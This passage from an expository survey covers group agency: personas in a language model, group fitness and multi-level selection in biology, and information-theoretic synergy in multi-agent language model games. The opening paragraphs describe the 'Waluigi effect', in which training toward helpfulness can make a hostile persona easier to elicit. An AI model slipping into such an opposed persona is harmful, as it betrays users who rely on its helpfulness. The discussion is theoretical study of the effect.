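Lee and colleagues apply the theory to personas inside a single language model to try to explain the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model towards one trait, such as helpfulness, can make an opposing trait, such as hostility, easier to elicit. They treat the model's behaviour as a logarithmic pool of personas. If training gives more weight to a benevolent persona but keeps the model's overall behaviour nearly the same, other personas must offset the added influence. Either personas that pull in a similar direction lose weight, or personas that pull the other way gain it. If there is only one opposed persona and none of the similar ones loses weight, the opposed persona must gain weight once the benevolent one's increase is large enough.

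They also prove that deliberately bringing out the opposed persona and then suppressing it reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than reinforcing the benevolent persona alone does. The result is an approximation for small changes to the model, and it assumes the same limit on total change in both cases.

Lee and colleagues support these claims with proofs, not experiments on language models. The proofs show what would happen in a model with this structure, but not that actual models have it. Finding a set of personas that fits a model's outputs wouldn't establish this either, because a mathematical decomposition always exists, whether or not the model contains anything like subagents. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution giving every outcome some probability is a logarithmic pool of several different distributions, even with weights chosen in advance. To test the explanation,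 a researcher would have to identify the personas independently, change the weight of one and check whether the others shifted as predicted.

The theory describes how parts combine at a single moment, such as the choice of the next word, so it does not automatically apply to a team of models. A program that averages several models' log-probabilities before choosing each word pools them logarithmically, and one that picks a model at random to answer pools them linearly, but a team that exchanges messages may do neither.

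### Stability and independence

The argument from violations is about whether the group's goal is independent of its members' wishes. Endorsement is better evidence of stability because members who benefit from an arrangement have less reason to leave or change it. The two approaches conflict only if we treat each as a definition of group agency. A firm that all its employees resent can still plan flexibly and pursue its goals if they comply. It is therefore an agent under the functional definition, but not under one that requires endorsement.

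Endorsement isn't sufficient for agency either. The two agents that share a server would both endorse a binding contract to limit their requests, but the contract wouldn't determine what the pair should do if a third program started to flood the server.

The prediction that a Pareto violation will lead to breakdown also assumes that members can leave or renegotiate. Members of an AI team often can't, because a developer's script determines which agents take part and what each may do. The three purchasing agents that all preferred supplier x might go on signing contracts with y indefinitely. A researcher could let them talk freely and change their procedure. If they switch to x, the violation was probably a failure of coordination. If they don't, something else is keeping them with y, possibly a line in the script rather than a goal of the team.

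## Group fitness and individual fitness in biology

Biologists disagree in a similar way about when a group becomes an individual. Some look for groups that succeed at their members' expense, and others look for groups whose members have stopped competing. Biologists use fitness in place of preference, so the question applies to cells and insects even if they don't want anything. An organism's fitness is roughly its expected number of offspring. It is the product of viability, the chance of surviving long enough to reproduce, and fecundity, the average number of offspring if it does.

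A population evolves by natural selection if its members vary, if the variation affects how many offspring they leave, and if offspring resemble their parents. Cells inside a body can meet these conditions as well as whole organisms can, which is why a cancer can spread through a body that it is killing. Multi-level selection theory describes selection at several levels at once, such as among cells and among the bodies they form. It also covers evolutionary transitions in individuality, in which organisms that once lived independently become parts of a new organism, as when single cells gave rise to multicellular life.

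### Two ways to count a group's offspring

In 1988, John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler distinguished two meanings of group fitness. The first is the average number of offspring that a group's members leave. This measure suits questions about how altruism spreads among individuals, and it applies even to groups that never reproduce as groups. Bossert, Qi and Weymark (2012), in *Extensive Social Choice and the Measurement of Group Fitness in Biological Hierarchies*, mention slime moulds whose single-celled amoebae gather for a time and then disperse.

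The second is the number of offspring groups. In the late Cretaceous, mollusc species with wide geographic ranges gave rise to more daughter species than those with narrow ranges. Daughter species tended to inherit their parent species' range size, so wide ranges became more common. Here the species are the units that reproduce, and their fitness is measured by the number of daughter species, regardless of the number of individual molluscs.

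The two measures can rank colonies differently. Suppose two colonies, X and Y, each have 100 cells and then break up. X forms two daughter colonies of 50 cells, and Y forms five of 10. X is fitter on the first measure because it leaves one cell per original member, while Y leaves only half a cell. Y is fitter on the second because it leaves more colonies.

### Fitness in place of utility

Theorists have long argued about whether a group's fitness is just the total or average of its members' fitnesses. Okasha (2009), in *Individuals, groups, fitness and utility*, compares this with the problem of deriving a group's preference from its members' utilities. In the biological case, the options are states of the world, which specify details such as the available nutrients and how the cells divide their tasks. Each member has a fitness in each state, and an aggregation rule uses these fitnesses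 to rank the states by the group's fitness.

Bossert and colleagues concentrate on three of the conditions that Okasha carries over from social choice theory:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule produces a ranking whatever the members' fitnesses are.
- **Pareto indifference.** If each member is equally fit in two states, the group is equally fit in both.
- **Independence.** The ranking of two states depends only on the members' fitnesses in those two states.

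Together they imply that the group's fitness in a state depends only on the fitness of each member in that state. Many rules satisfy this, such as setting the group's fitness equal to that of its least fit member. A standard theorem singles out total fitness by adding three conditions. The first is anonymity, and the second is a strict Pareto condition, under which the group is fitter if at least one member is fitter and none is less fit. The third, cardinal unit comparability, requires that the ranking of states stay the same if we add a constant to each member's fitness in every state, even if the constant differs between members. This means that only the sizes of members' gains and losses affect the ranking.

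A case with two cells shows why these conditions make total fitness the measure of what is better for the group. Suppose the cells have fitnesses of 3 and 1 in one state, written (3, 1), and 2 each in another, written (2, 2). Subtracting 2 from the first cell's fitness in both states, and 1 from the second cell's, leaves a comparison between (1, 0) and (0, 1). By anonymity these are equally good for the group, so (3, 1) and (2, 2) must be equally good. By the strict Pareto condition, (4, 1) is better than (3, 1), so it is also better than (2, 2). A state is therefore better for the group when its total fitness is higher. If the number of members is fixed, average fitness gives the same ranking.

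Harsanyi's theorem uses lotteries to derive a weighted sum, whereas here the sum depends on an assumption about how to measure fitness. The assumption is open to doubt because a fitness of zero means leaving no offspring, and adding a constant hides that. Anonymity also has exceptions. Okasha notes that swapping fitnesses between members can change the sex ratio of later generations and therefore the group's long-run success.

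In this setting, a Pareto violation occurs when the group is fitter in state y although every member is fitter in state x. According to Bossert and colleagues, Okasha suggested that such violations, or violations of Pareto indifference, help to explain how a group's fitness becomes decoupled from its members' fitnesses during an evolutionary transition.

### Cells that specialise

The standard example is the volvocine green algae, which range from single cells to colonies of up to 50,000 cells. The cells swim by beating their flagella, which also stirs the surrounding water, but a cell cannot divide while it has flagella. Each cell therefore faces a trade-off between staying alive and reproducing. In the largest colonies, those of *Volvox*, some cells only swim (the soma) and others only reproduce (the germ line).

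Michod (2006), in *The group covariance effect and fitness trade-offs during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, measures a colony's fitness by averaging its cells' viabilities $v_i$ and their fecundities $b_i$ separately, and then multiplying the two averages:

$$W = V B, \qquad V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i, \qquad B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i b_i.$$

A cell's own fitness is $v_i b_i$. Compare a colony of two specialists with a colony of two generalists:

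| | Cell 1 (viability, fecundity) | Cell 2 (viability, fecundity) | Fitness of each cell | Fitness of the colony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Generalists | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Each specialist has a fitness of zero, because one kind never reproduces and the other wouldn't survive to reproduce. But the colony's average survival and average reproduction are both 0.5, so its fitness is 0.25. The colony of specialists is fitter than the colony of generalists even though every cell in it is less fit, which is a Pareto violation.

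The gap between the colony's fitness and the average fitness of its cells, $\bar w$, is a covariance. By definition, the covariance of viability and fecundity is the average of their products minus the product of their averages, so

$$W = \bar w - \mathrm{Cov}(v, b).$$

Among the specialists the covariance is −0.25, because the cell with high viability has low fecundity and vice versa. The generalists are identical, so their covariance is zero and the colony's fitness equals the average.

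Even with a negative covariance, specialisation raises the colony's fitness only when the trade-off is convex, which here means that half the effort produces less than half the result. If a cell that splits its effort equally could reach (0.5, 0.5), a colony of generalists would score 0.25, the same as the specialists' colony. If it could reach (0.6, 0.6), the generalists' colony would score 0.36, compared with 0.25 for the specialists.

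Michod simulated 10,000 cells in groups of six, with a convex trade-off between viability $v$ and fecundity $b$, $v = e^{-4b}$. After 100 generations, the cells had split completely into those that reproduced and those that kept the group alive. A solitary cell reached its maximum fitness of about 0.092 at a fecundity of 0.25, and this fitness was roughly half that of the groups. With linear or concave trade-offs, all the cells ended up with the same intermediate reproductive effort.

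The simulation assumed no selection within groups, much as in the real algae, whose colonies each grow from a single cell and so consist of close genetic copies. But the smaller colonies are clones too, and their cells don't specialise. Michod argues that cells specialise in larger colonies because the trade-off becomes more convex as colonies grow and reproduction becomes a greater burden. Close kinship seems to be necessary for a new individual of this kind, but not sufficient.

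### The violation depends on what one aggregates

Bossert and colleagues reply that the colony's fitness still depends only on facts about its cells. They use a table with a row for each cell, one column for viability and another for fecundity. One can multiply across each row to get each cell's fitness and then combine the results, or combine each column first and then multiply. Michod's index uses the second method, as the software reviewers did when they voted on each premise before drawing the conclusion.

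In one of their examples, which uses sums instead of averages, two cells each have a viability of 2 and a fecundity of 3. In another state, the second cell has a viability of 3 and a fecundity of 2. Each cell's fitness is 6 in both states, but the index rises from 4 × 6 = 24 to 5 × 5 = 25, so the group's fitness does not supervene on its cells' fitnesses. It does supervene on their viabilities and fecundities, and the index respects unanimity in those terms, since raising every cell's viability and fecundity always raises the group's fitness. The comparison between specialists and generalists no longer violates unanimity, because each specialist is better than a generalist in one respect and worse in the other.

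They model this with a branch of social choice theory in which several outside evaluators each assign utilities to everyone. They treat viability and fecundity as two such evaluators, and can add other characteristics where they matter, such as success at foraging and defence in a honeybee colony. The rule can also change with group size, so that a small group's fitness is the sum of its members' fitnesses and a large group's follows Michod's index. In *Measuring Group Fitness in a Biological Hierarchy* (2013), the same three economists argue that some of the conditions behind the index are unsuitable at certain stages of the transition.

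This answers the claim that a violation makes the group's fitness irreducible, at least for Michod's index, which is defined as a function of the cells' viabilities and fecundities. The general thesis that facts about the members explain a group's fitness is harder to assess, because anyone who finds a group that doesn't fit can add another characteristic to the list. Bossert and colleagues acknowledge that they presuppose this thesis rather than prove it.

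Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, explain that a cell's "fitness" of zero is counterfactual, meaning the cell would have zero fitness if it lived alone. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith had objected that the fitness of cells inside a colony doesn't fall to zero. Shelton and Michod reply that Michod's model never implied that it did.

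The clarification weakens the example as a case of a group acting against its members. Suppose we measure a cell's fitness by the offspring it leaves inside the colony, where all cells share the colony's chance of survival. The colony of specialists survives with a probability of 0.5, and its germ cell then leaves one offspring, so the germ cell's fitness is 0.5 and the somatic cell's is zero. Each generalist's fitness is still 0.16. The germ cell is now better off among specialists and only the somatic cell is worse off, so the Pareto violation disappears. The covariance term also disappears, because a cell's fitness is now $V b_i$, which averages to $VB$, the fitness of the colony.

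Counterfactual fitness is a good measure of how much the cells have come to depend on one another, though a poor measure of whether the group harms them. A kidney would fare badly outside the body, but this is not evidence that the body harms it.

### A herd of fast deer

Group fitness is also hard to measure because a trait can benefit a group without having evolved for that reason, as the biologist George Williams pointed out in the 1960s. If fast deer escape predators more often, a herd with many fast deer will lose fewer members than other herds. The herd's success is a by-product of each deer's speed, and each deer would do equally well in any other herd.

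The most widely used tool for separating levels of selection, an equation published by George Price, cannot recognise such by-products. Let $z$ be 1 for a fast deer and 0 for a slow one, and let $w$ be the number of offspring a deer leaves. For each herd $k$, let $Z_k$ be the proportion of fast deer and $W_k$ the average number of offspring. If the herds are equally large and offspring run as fast as their parents, the proportion of fast deer in the whole population changes by

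$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W_k, Z_k)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Cov}_k(w, z)]}{\bar w}.$$

The first term compares herds with one another, and biologists often read it as group selection. The second compares deer within each herd and averages the results.

Suppose one herd has three fast deer and one slow deer, and another has one fast and three slow. Each fast deer leaves three offspring and each slow deer leaves one, so the proportion of fast deer rises from 50 to 75 per cent. The first herd averages 2.5 offspring per deer and the second 1.5, so the first term is 0.0625 and the second 0.1875. The equation attributes a quarter of the change to group selection, although a deer's herd has no effect on how many offspring it leaves.

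Sober's *A Philosopher Looks at the Units of Selection* (2008) describes a more extreme version with two groups of zebras, one all fast and the other all slow. No zebra differs from others in its group, so the whole change counts as group selection under the equation.

Contextual analysis avoids the mistake in the case of the two herds. It fits a regression in which an individual's fitness may depend on both its own trait and the average trait of its group:

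$$w = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z + \beta_2 Z.$$

Group selection then requires $\beta_2$ to differ from zero, which means that an individual's group must affect its fitness. For the two herds, $\beta_1$ is 2 and $\beta_2$ is 0, so all the selection is individual. The regression can't separate the two effects for the zebras, because every animal's speed equals its group's average.

Even where it works, contextual analysis can count a case as group selection when the groups are equally successful, which many biologists find odd. Suppose that each herd's pasture supports exactly eight offspring, and that within a herd a fast deer leaves three times as many as a slow one. A fast deer then leaves 2.4 offspring in the mostly fast herd and 4 in the mostly slow herd, because it has less competition there. Under contextual analysis this is group selection, since the herd affects its members' success, even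 though both herds produce the same number of offspring. Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, shows that the two methods imply different views of what group selection is. According to Shelton and Michod, he concluded in his later book on the subject that neither method can unequivocally be said to separate the levels.

Shelton and Michod propose asking how each individual would do without its group. They split the change in a trait into the part that would have happened anyway and the part that depends on living in groups. For the deer and the zebras, the group-dependent part is zero. The method also works for colonies of identical cells, where the regression fails. In their model of early volvocine colonies, cells divide their effort between growing and avoiding death, and living in a larger colony lowers the death rate. If this benefit is tiny,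 the group-dependent part of selection is tiny too, but under Price's equation all the selection would still count as group selection.

This comparison requires knowing how the members would fare alone. That is feasible to find out for an alga that can be separated into cells, but much harder for a species or an ecosystem. The comparison also shows only that living in a group affects how the members fare. Deer that are safer in a herd because more animals watch for wolves would pass the test, but the herd could still be far from an individual in its own right.

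### One process or two?

Pierrick Bourrat, a philosopher of biology, goes further and denies that there are distinct levels of selection. He argues that group selection appears independent because of an unfair comparison. If we measure the fitness of individuals and collectives in the same environment and over the same period, selection of collectives is a by-product of individual selection, and the two levels are two ways of describing a single process.

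The blog post *Pierrick Bourrat on levels, time, and fitness, part 2* describes how Bourrat applies this to sexual reproduction. Asexual organisms have the advantage while conditions are stable, but sexual species last longer when conditions change. The apparent conflict between individual selection for asexual reproduction and species selection against it comes from comparing the fitness of individuals over one or a few generations with the fitness of species over thousands or millions. Over the longer period, sexual individuals also leave more descendants.

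In the earlier example, colony X left more cells than colony Y, but Y left more daughter colonies. If every daughter colony grows to 100 cells before it reproduces, X's two daughters will soon contain 200 cells in total and Y's five will contain 500. Y therefore ranks above X whether we count colonies immediately or cells a little later.

Bourrat's argument works well against inferring a separate force from a conflict between the two counts, but it seems weaker as a reason to deny that groups matter. Y has more descendant cells because it split into many colonies, and one couldn't predict this from how fast individual cells divide. Similarly, a firm's profits can equal the sum of its departments' profits even if the departments would have earned different amounts separately. Contextual analysis and counterfactual fitness address whether a group's organisation affects its members, which is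 a separate question from whether the group can be redescribed in terms of them.

### Colonies as maximising agents

All these methods look for selection among groups. In *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), Gardner and Grafen argue that this is the wrong test of whether a group is an adapted individual. Selection between groups may favour cooperation while selection within them favours cheating, and the population can then settle at a compromise that is best for neither the group nor its members. In that case group selection is occurring, but the group is not an adapted individual.

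Gardner and Grafen ask when a group can be treated as an agent trying to maximise its reproductive success, with the group's observable traits as the agent's strategy. They look for six mathematical links between this description and changes in gene frequency. For example, if every group already has the best possible traits, no gene should be spreading and no rare new variant should be able to spread. If all groups fall equally short of the best, some rare variant should be able to spread. And if no gene is spreading and no rare new variant could spread, every group must have the best possible traits.

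All six links hold when the members of each group are genetically identical. Four hold when the members differ but something completely prevents them from competing. One of the two that fail is the claim that some improvement can always spread, presumably because a rare gene in a mixed group may be unable to improve the group on its own. In general, none of the six holds when members differ and compete. On this criterion, a group is an adapted unit only if conflict within it is absent or fully suppressed.

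Gardner and Grafen conclude that mechanisms for suppressing conflict are not group adaptations, because they evolve before the group qualifies as a maximising agent. For example, workers in many insect colonies destroy eggs laid by other workers, and this policing evolves while there is still conflict to suppress. In *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, Michod instead counts the policing of cells and a separate germ line among the first true functions of the group. The disagreement is partly about the word "adaptation", since both sides accept that these mechanisms help to turn a group into an individual.

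The original analysis did not allow for a permanent division between queens and workers, although insect colonies were the first groups that biologists called superorganisms. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extends the analysis to this case. If only the queen reproduces, there is no selection within the colony, because no other member can leave more offspring than its nestmates. All six links then hold whether the colony's traits are determined by the queen's genes, the workers' genes, or both. When the workers' genes play a part, one link holds non-trivially only if the workers are related to the queen, because otherwise a colony could thrive thanks to its workers' genes without passing those genes on.

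In the case where the queen's genes determine everything, the colony is a maximising agent, although one member's genes explain what it does. This resembles Hobbes's company, which has a single spokesperson.

These results concern the direction of selection in models where colonies don't interact and genes fully determine their traits. They do not show that any actual colony is optimal. Gardner and Grafen also admit that their choice of goal is largely arbitrary. They assume that the group maximises its reproductive success because earlier writers on superorganisms made the same assumption.

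Okasha moved towards a similar emphasis in his later book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). He argues that treating an organism as an agent with a goal presupposes "unity of purpose", meaning that its evolved traits work together towards a single overall goal. Conflict within the organism undermines this unity. For example, a gene that spreads by getting into more than its fair share of sperm, while reducing the animal's fertility, gives the animal a trait that serves a different end from its other traits. Since few organisms are entirely free of such conflicts, unity of purpose presumably comes in degrees.

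A *Volvox* colony shows both unity of purpose and the Pareto violation, two signs of a group agent that seem opposed. Its specialised cells would have zero fitness alone, so on Okasha's earlier comparison the colony succeeds while every member does badly. But the cells are clones, so a somatic cell that never divides loses nothing genetically when the germ cells reproduce instead. The two signs are compatible because they are based on different measures of what is good for a cell. A biologist who reports that a group goes against its members' interests has to say whether that means how the members would fare alone, how many offspring they have within the group, or how far their genes spread.

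Even complete unity of purpose is not enough for agency in Pettit's sense, which also requires flexibility. His example is a sunflower, a well-integrated organism whose parts all contribute to its reproduction but which lacks that flexibility. Gardner and Grafen call a group an agent to describe what selection has shaped it to do. An ant colony that reroutes its foragers around a flooded path also gives evidence of flexibility, which no measure of fitness captures.

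## Information that only the whole group carries

The tests described so far require knowing what the members of a group want, believe or need, which is hard to establish for language models. Information theory offers a test that needs only a record of what the members did. Researchers look for outcomes that they can predict from the members' combined behaviour but not from any one member's.

### Mutual information and its parts

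Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Suppose one agent tosses a coin to answer yes or no. If a second agent always repeats the first one's answer, either answer reveals the other, so the two share 1 bit. If the second agent tosses its own coin, they share 0 bits. In symbols,

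$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of $Y$, meaning its uncertainty in bits, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains on average after one learns $X$.

This single number doesn't show how two sources divide the information between them. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, give the example of two letters. If both contain the same message, either one is enough. If one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, neither letter alone gives the recipient any information about the message, but together they give all of it.

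Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, separates these cases. It splits the information that two sources carry about a target into redundant information $R$, which either source provides; unique information $U_1$ and $U_2$, which only one of them provides; and synergistic information $S$, which only the two together provide:

$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2,$$
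$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

The purest case of synergy is the exclusive-or, a rule that returns 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. If both bits are fair coin tosses, there are four equally likely cases:

| First bit | Second bit | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who knows only one of the two bits still faces even odds on the result, so each bit alone carries 0 bits of information about the exclusive-or. Someone who knows both bits knows the result, so together they carry 1 bit. If none of the four parts can be negative, the first two equations make $R$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ zero, and the third gives $S = 1$. A staircase light with a switch at each end works this way, because flicking either switch always changes it.

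Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y) = S - R.$$

*Synergy as the failure of distributivity* (Sevostianov and Feinerman, 2024) points out that the whole can provide more or less information than its parts added together. It provides more if synergy exceeds redundancy.

### A guessing game without communication

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of ten language model agents playing a game that other researchers had designed for people. Each agent proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Each agent can see its own earlier guesses and the group's results, but not the other agents' guesses or how many other agents there are. The agents cannot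 communicate.

Suppose ten agents each guess a number, and their guesses must add up to a target. If the agents always make the same guess as each other, they can succeed only when the target is a multiple of ten. For a target of 123, the total is 120 if every agent guesses 12 and 130 if every agent guesses 13, so agents that all search in the same sensible way swing between too low and too high. To reach 123, three agents could guess 13 while the other seven guess 12.

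Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also received an invented identity, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third condition, which Riedl calls "theory of mind", kept the personas. Its prompt also told agents to think about what the others might guess and what roles they might play, and to adjust their own guesses to complement them.

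Riedl recorded how far each guess was from an equal share of the target number and reduced this to "high" or "low". The first test, emergence capacity, uses two agents' current guesses as the sources and their next guesses as the target. Riedl calculated the synergy for every pair in the group and took the median.

The second test, the practical criterion, concerns the group's total error $V$. It checks whether the current error predicts the next one better than the members' guesses $X_1, \dots, X_n$ do when one adds up what each predicts separately:

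$$I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}).$$

A third test measures how much information any three agents' guesses give about the group's next error, and how much of that information the best pair among the three gives alone. Riedl also used an ordinary statistical model to check whether the agents in a group differed consistently in how high they guessed or in how their guesses changed over time.

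Since high scores can arise by chance, Riedl compared them with scores from shuffled records. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which removes any stable identities. Another rearranges short blocks of rounds, which disrupts patterns that develop over time. As a further control, Riedl subtracted the behaviour of simple programs that search by midpoints and ignore one another.

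### What the groups did

All three conditions showed some synergy, but the evidence is uneven. In the pairwise test, 37 per cent of the plain groups, 44 per cent of the persona groups and 18 per cent of the theory-of-mind groups scored significantly above their shuffled records, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. On the practical criterion, only 3.5 per cent of all groups did. Pooling the groups still gave a highly significant result, and the median score was about 0.07 bits above the shuffled baseline after Riedl removed steady trends. The results on the practical criterion therefore support a small average tendency towards synergy, but they can't show which particular groups were synergistic.

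The conditions differed more clearly in how the agents' guesses related to the shared target. In the plain and persona groups, three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error no better than in shuffled records. In the theory-of-mind groups, they predicted it much better than chance. Consistent differences between agents were more common in the persona groups than in the plain groups, and most common in the theory-of-mind groups.

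Riedl concludes that only the theory-of-mind prompt produced distinct roles aligned on the shared goal. The persona groups had distinct roles, but these were not aligned in that way. In the plain groups, the agents' movements were correlated over time, and the differences between agents came mostly from random variation. The agents' written reasoning fits this account. In one theory-of-mind group, an agent rounded its midpoint down to 8 in case others rounded theirs up, while another with the same feedback settled on 6.

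The theory-of-mind groups were the best aligned, but their agents' guesses carried largely redundant information about the group's error. A third agent's guess added almost nothing to the information from the best pair, and pairwise synergy was weaker than in the other two conditions.

These groups weren't significantly more successful either. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both tended to do better. Riedl also tested whether the theory-of-mind prompt raised success by raising synergy, and the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the experiment is good evidence that prompts change how agents coordinate. It is only weak evidence that synergy helps them succeed.

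Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per model and condition:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, plain | 11% | 53% | 60% | 51% |
| Success, persona | 14% | 59% | 75% | 71% |
| Success, theory of mind | 5.5% | 61% | 71% | 58% |
| Distinct roles, plain | 86% | 68% | 64% | 89% |
| Distinct roles, persona | 92% | 77% | 77% | 94% |
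| Distinct roles, theory of mind | 80% | 86% | 86% | 97% |

At least 80 per cent of the Llama 8B groups had agents with distinct roles, yet most of these groups failed, so agents can differ consistently without complementing one another. Gemini and Qwen3 succeeded more often with personas alone than when their agents were also told to think about the others. For Qwen3, three agents' guesses didn't significantly predict the group's error. Its agents often reasoned in circles about what the others might be doing, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

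### Should claims of emergence rest on synergy?

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas proposed a general rule in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about the outcome of interest. Researchers use "synergy" for several things, such as interactions between components of a language model, the advantage of a team over a single agent, and the benefit of pairing people with AI. Riedl and Rosas argue that without a shared criterion, nobody can compare claims of synergy or properly dispute them.

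They would keep the existing measures, which they regard as partial views of the same decomposition. One example is ensemble gain, the amount by which a team outperforms its members. Suppose that a safe has a two-digit code, and that each of two agents knows one digit. Together they can open the safe, which neither can do alone, but each contributes a digit that the other lacks, so intuitively all the information is unique. Now suppose the code is a single digit, the last digit of the sum of two random digits, and each agent knows one of the two. Neither agent's digit alone reveals anything about the code, but together they determine it, so the information is synergistic. The team outperforms its members in both cases, and only the decomposition distinguishes them. Another measure, O-information, gives the balance between synergy and redundancy, so it can't distinguish a system with plenty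 of both from one with little of either.

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), Riedl and Rosas apply the same vocabulary inside a single model, measuring synergy between attention heads, the components that let a language model relate different parts of a text. Removing the most synergistic heads reduced performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant ones.

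They also discuss an experiment in which people working with an AI improved even on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone. They argue that neither unique nor redundant information can explain the improvement on the hardest of these questions, so it must be synergy. They count it as synergy even if the AI merely prompted people to recall something they already knew, because the recall depended on both. That follows from the definition, but the definition would also count recall prompted by a simple reminder, such as a knot in a handkerchief.

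Riedl and Rosas respond to the objection that full decompositions are hard to calculate by saying that the framework still helps explain what simpler tests capture, even where nobody calculates it in full. This seems to justify using the framework's vocabulary. The rule needs a stronger defense, because it makes emergence depend on whether synergy is above zero, and researchers often can't agree on that.

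### No agreed measure

The decomposition has three equations and four unknowns, so researchers have to add a definition of redundancy or one of the other parts. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) gives an example in which there is no unique information under some measures, while under others everything each source carries is unique.

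The and-gate, which returns 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, shows how the estimates can differ. With fair inputs, each input carries about 0.311 bits about the result and the two together carry 0.811, so $S - R$ is 0.189. A popular definition, minimum mutual information, sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which gives a redundancy of 0.311 and a synergy of 0.5. Riedl and Rosas use a different method and calculate a synergy of 0.311.

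Whether there is any synergy can also depend on the definition. Suppose that the safe's code consists of two independent random bits and each agent knows one. Williams and Beer's original measure gives 1 bit of redundancy between the agents, although neither knows anything that the other knows, and therefore 1 bit of synergy. Minimum mutual information gives the same result. Critics object that these measures compare the amount of information each source has but not its content. Under definitions that assign no redundancy to independent bits, there is no synergy in this example.

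Riedl's pairwise test uses the original measure, with minimum mutual information as a check, and its target has the same form as the two-bit code. If two agents never interact, and each has a 90 per cent chance of staying in its current state (high or low) from one round to the next, the test still finds about 0.53 bits of synergy. Shuffling blocks of rounds doesn't fully guard against this, because it also disrupts each agent's tendency to stay in the same state.

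Subtracting the behaviour of programs that ignore one another is a better safeguard, but Riedl's results depend heavily on the correction used. With guesses divided into three levels instead of two, only the theory-of-mind groups showed significant pairwise synergy after this subtraction. When Riedl removed steady trends instead, only the plain and persona groups showed it.

The data determine synergy minus redundancy, $S - R$, so a measure that overstates redundancy overstates synergy by the same amount. Riedl says minimum mutual information tends to overstate redundancy, but wrongly concludes that this makes it conservative about synergy.

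Partial information decomposition can become inconsistent when there are more than two sources. For example, suppose the three sources are two random bits and their exclusive-or, and the target is all three together. Each bit can be learned either from its own source or from the other two combined, so the decomposition has three redundant parts of 1 bit each. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) explains that these parts add up to 3 bits, although the sources carry only 2 bits in total.

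In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove that no decomposition can keep all three of these basic properties of ordinary information: no part is negative, information about a two-part target equals the information about one part plus the information about the other given the first, and relabelling the outcomes changes nothing. They compare the result to Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting rules. It also resembles List and Pettit's theorem, since researchers have to decide which attractive condition to give up.

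The number of parts also grows quickly, from 4 with two sources to 18 with three, 166 with four and 7,579 with five. Riedl and Rosas consider a full decomposition intractable for six or more sources. Riedl therefore tested pairs and trios within groups of ten, and these tests can miss synergy found only in larger subgroups.

### Short runs, chosen targets and shared signals

Short records can make unrelated things look related. If two people each toss a fair coin twice, there is a one-in-four chance that both coins change sides between tosses. In that case, each coin's results perfectly predict the other's, and the estimated shared information is 1 bit. The estimate is 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25 bits, although the true figure is 0. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) shows the same upward bias in simulations. In a small-sample experiment in *An Approximation Scheme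 for Multivariate Information based on Partial Information Decomposition* (2020), the bias was larger than the random error and was smaller for quantities with fewer variables.

Riedl's pairwise test estimates the frequencies of 16 combinations of current and next guesses, often from a short game. About 23 per cent of the groups finished before the tenth round. Riedl corrected for the resulting bias in several ways. With only two levels of error, the practical criterion can't exceed 1 bit, but the corrected scores ranged from about −4 to nearly 5. The shuffled baseline subtracted from the highest-scoring group's result must therefore have been almost 4 bits below zero. A group can have a positive corrected score simply because its shuffled records score even lower than its real one.

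Successful groups finish the game early, while failing groups have more time to develop patterns, which could make synergy look harmful. To limit this problem, Riedl used only the first ten rounds when relating synergy to success, and weighted the results to account for groups that had already finished.

The amount of synergy also depends on the target. Two random bits have 1 bit of synergy about their exclusive-or but none about the first bit, because that bit alone carries all the information. Riedl's theory-of-mind groups likewise scored low when the target was a pair's next guesses and high when the target for trios was the group's next error. Riedl and Rosas accept that the theory doesn't determine the right parts, target or timescale, and recommend trying several.

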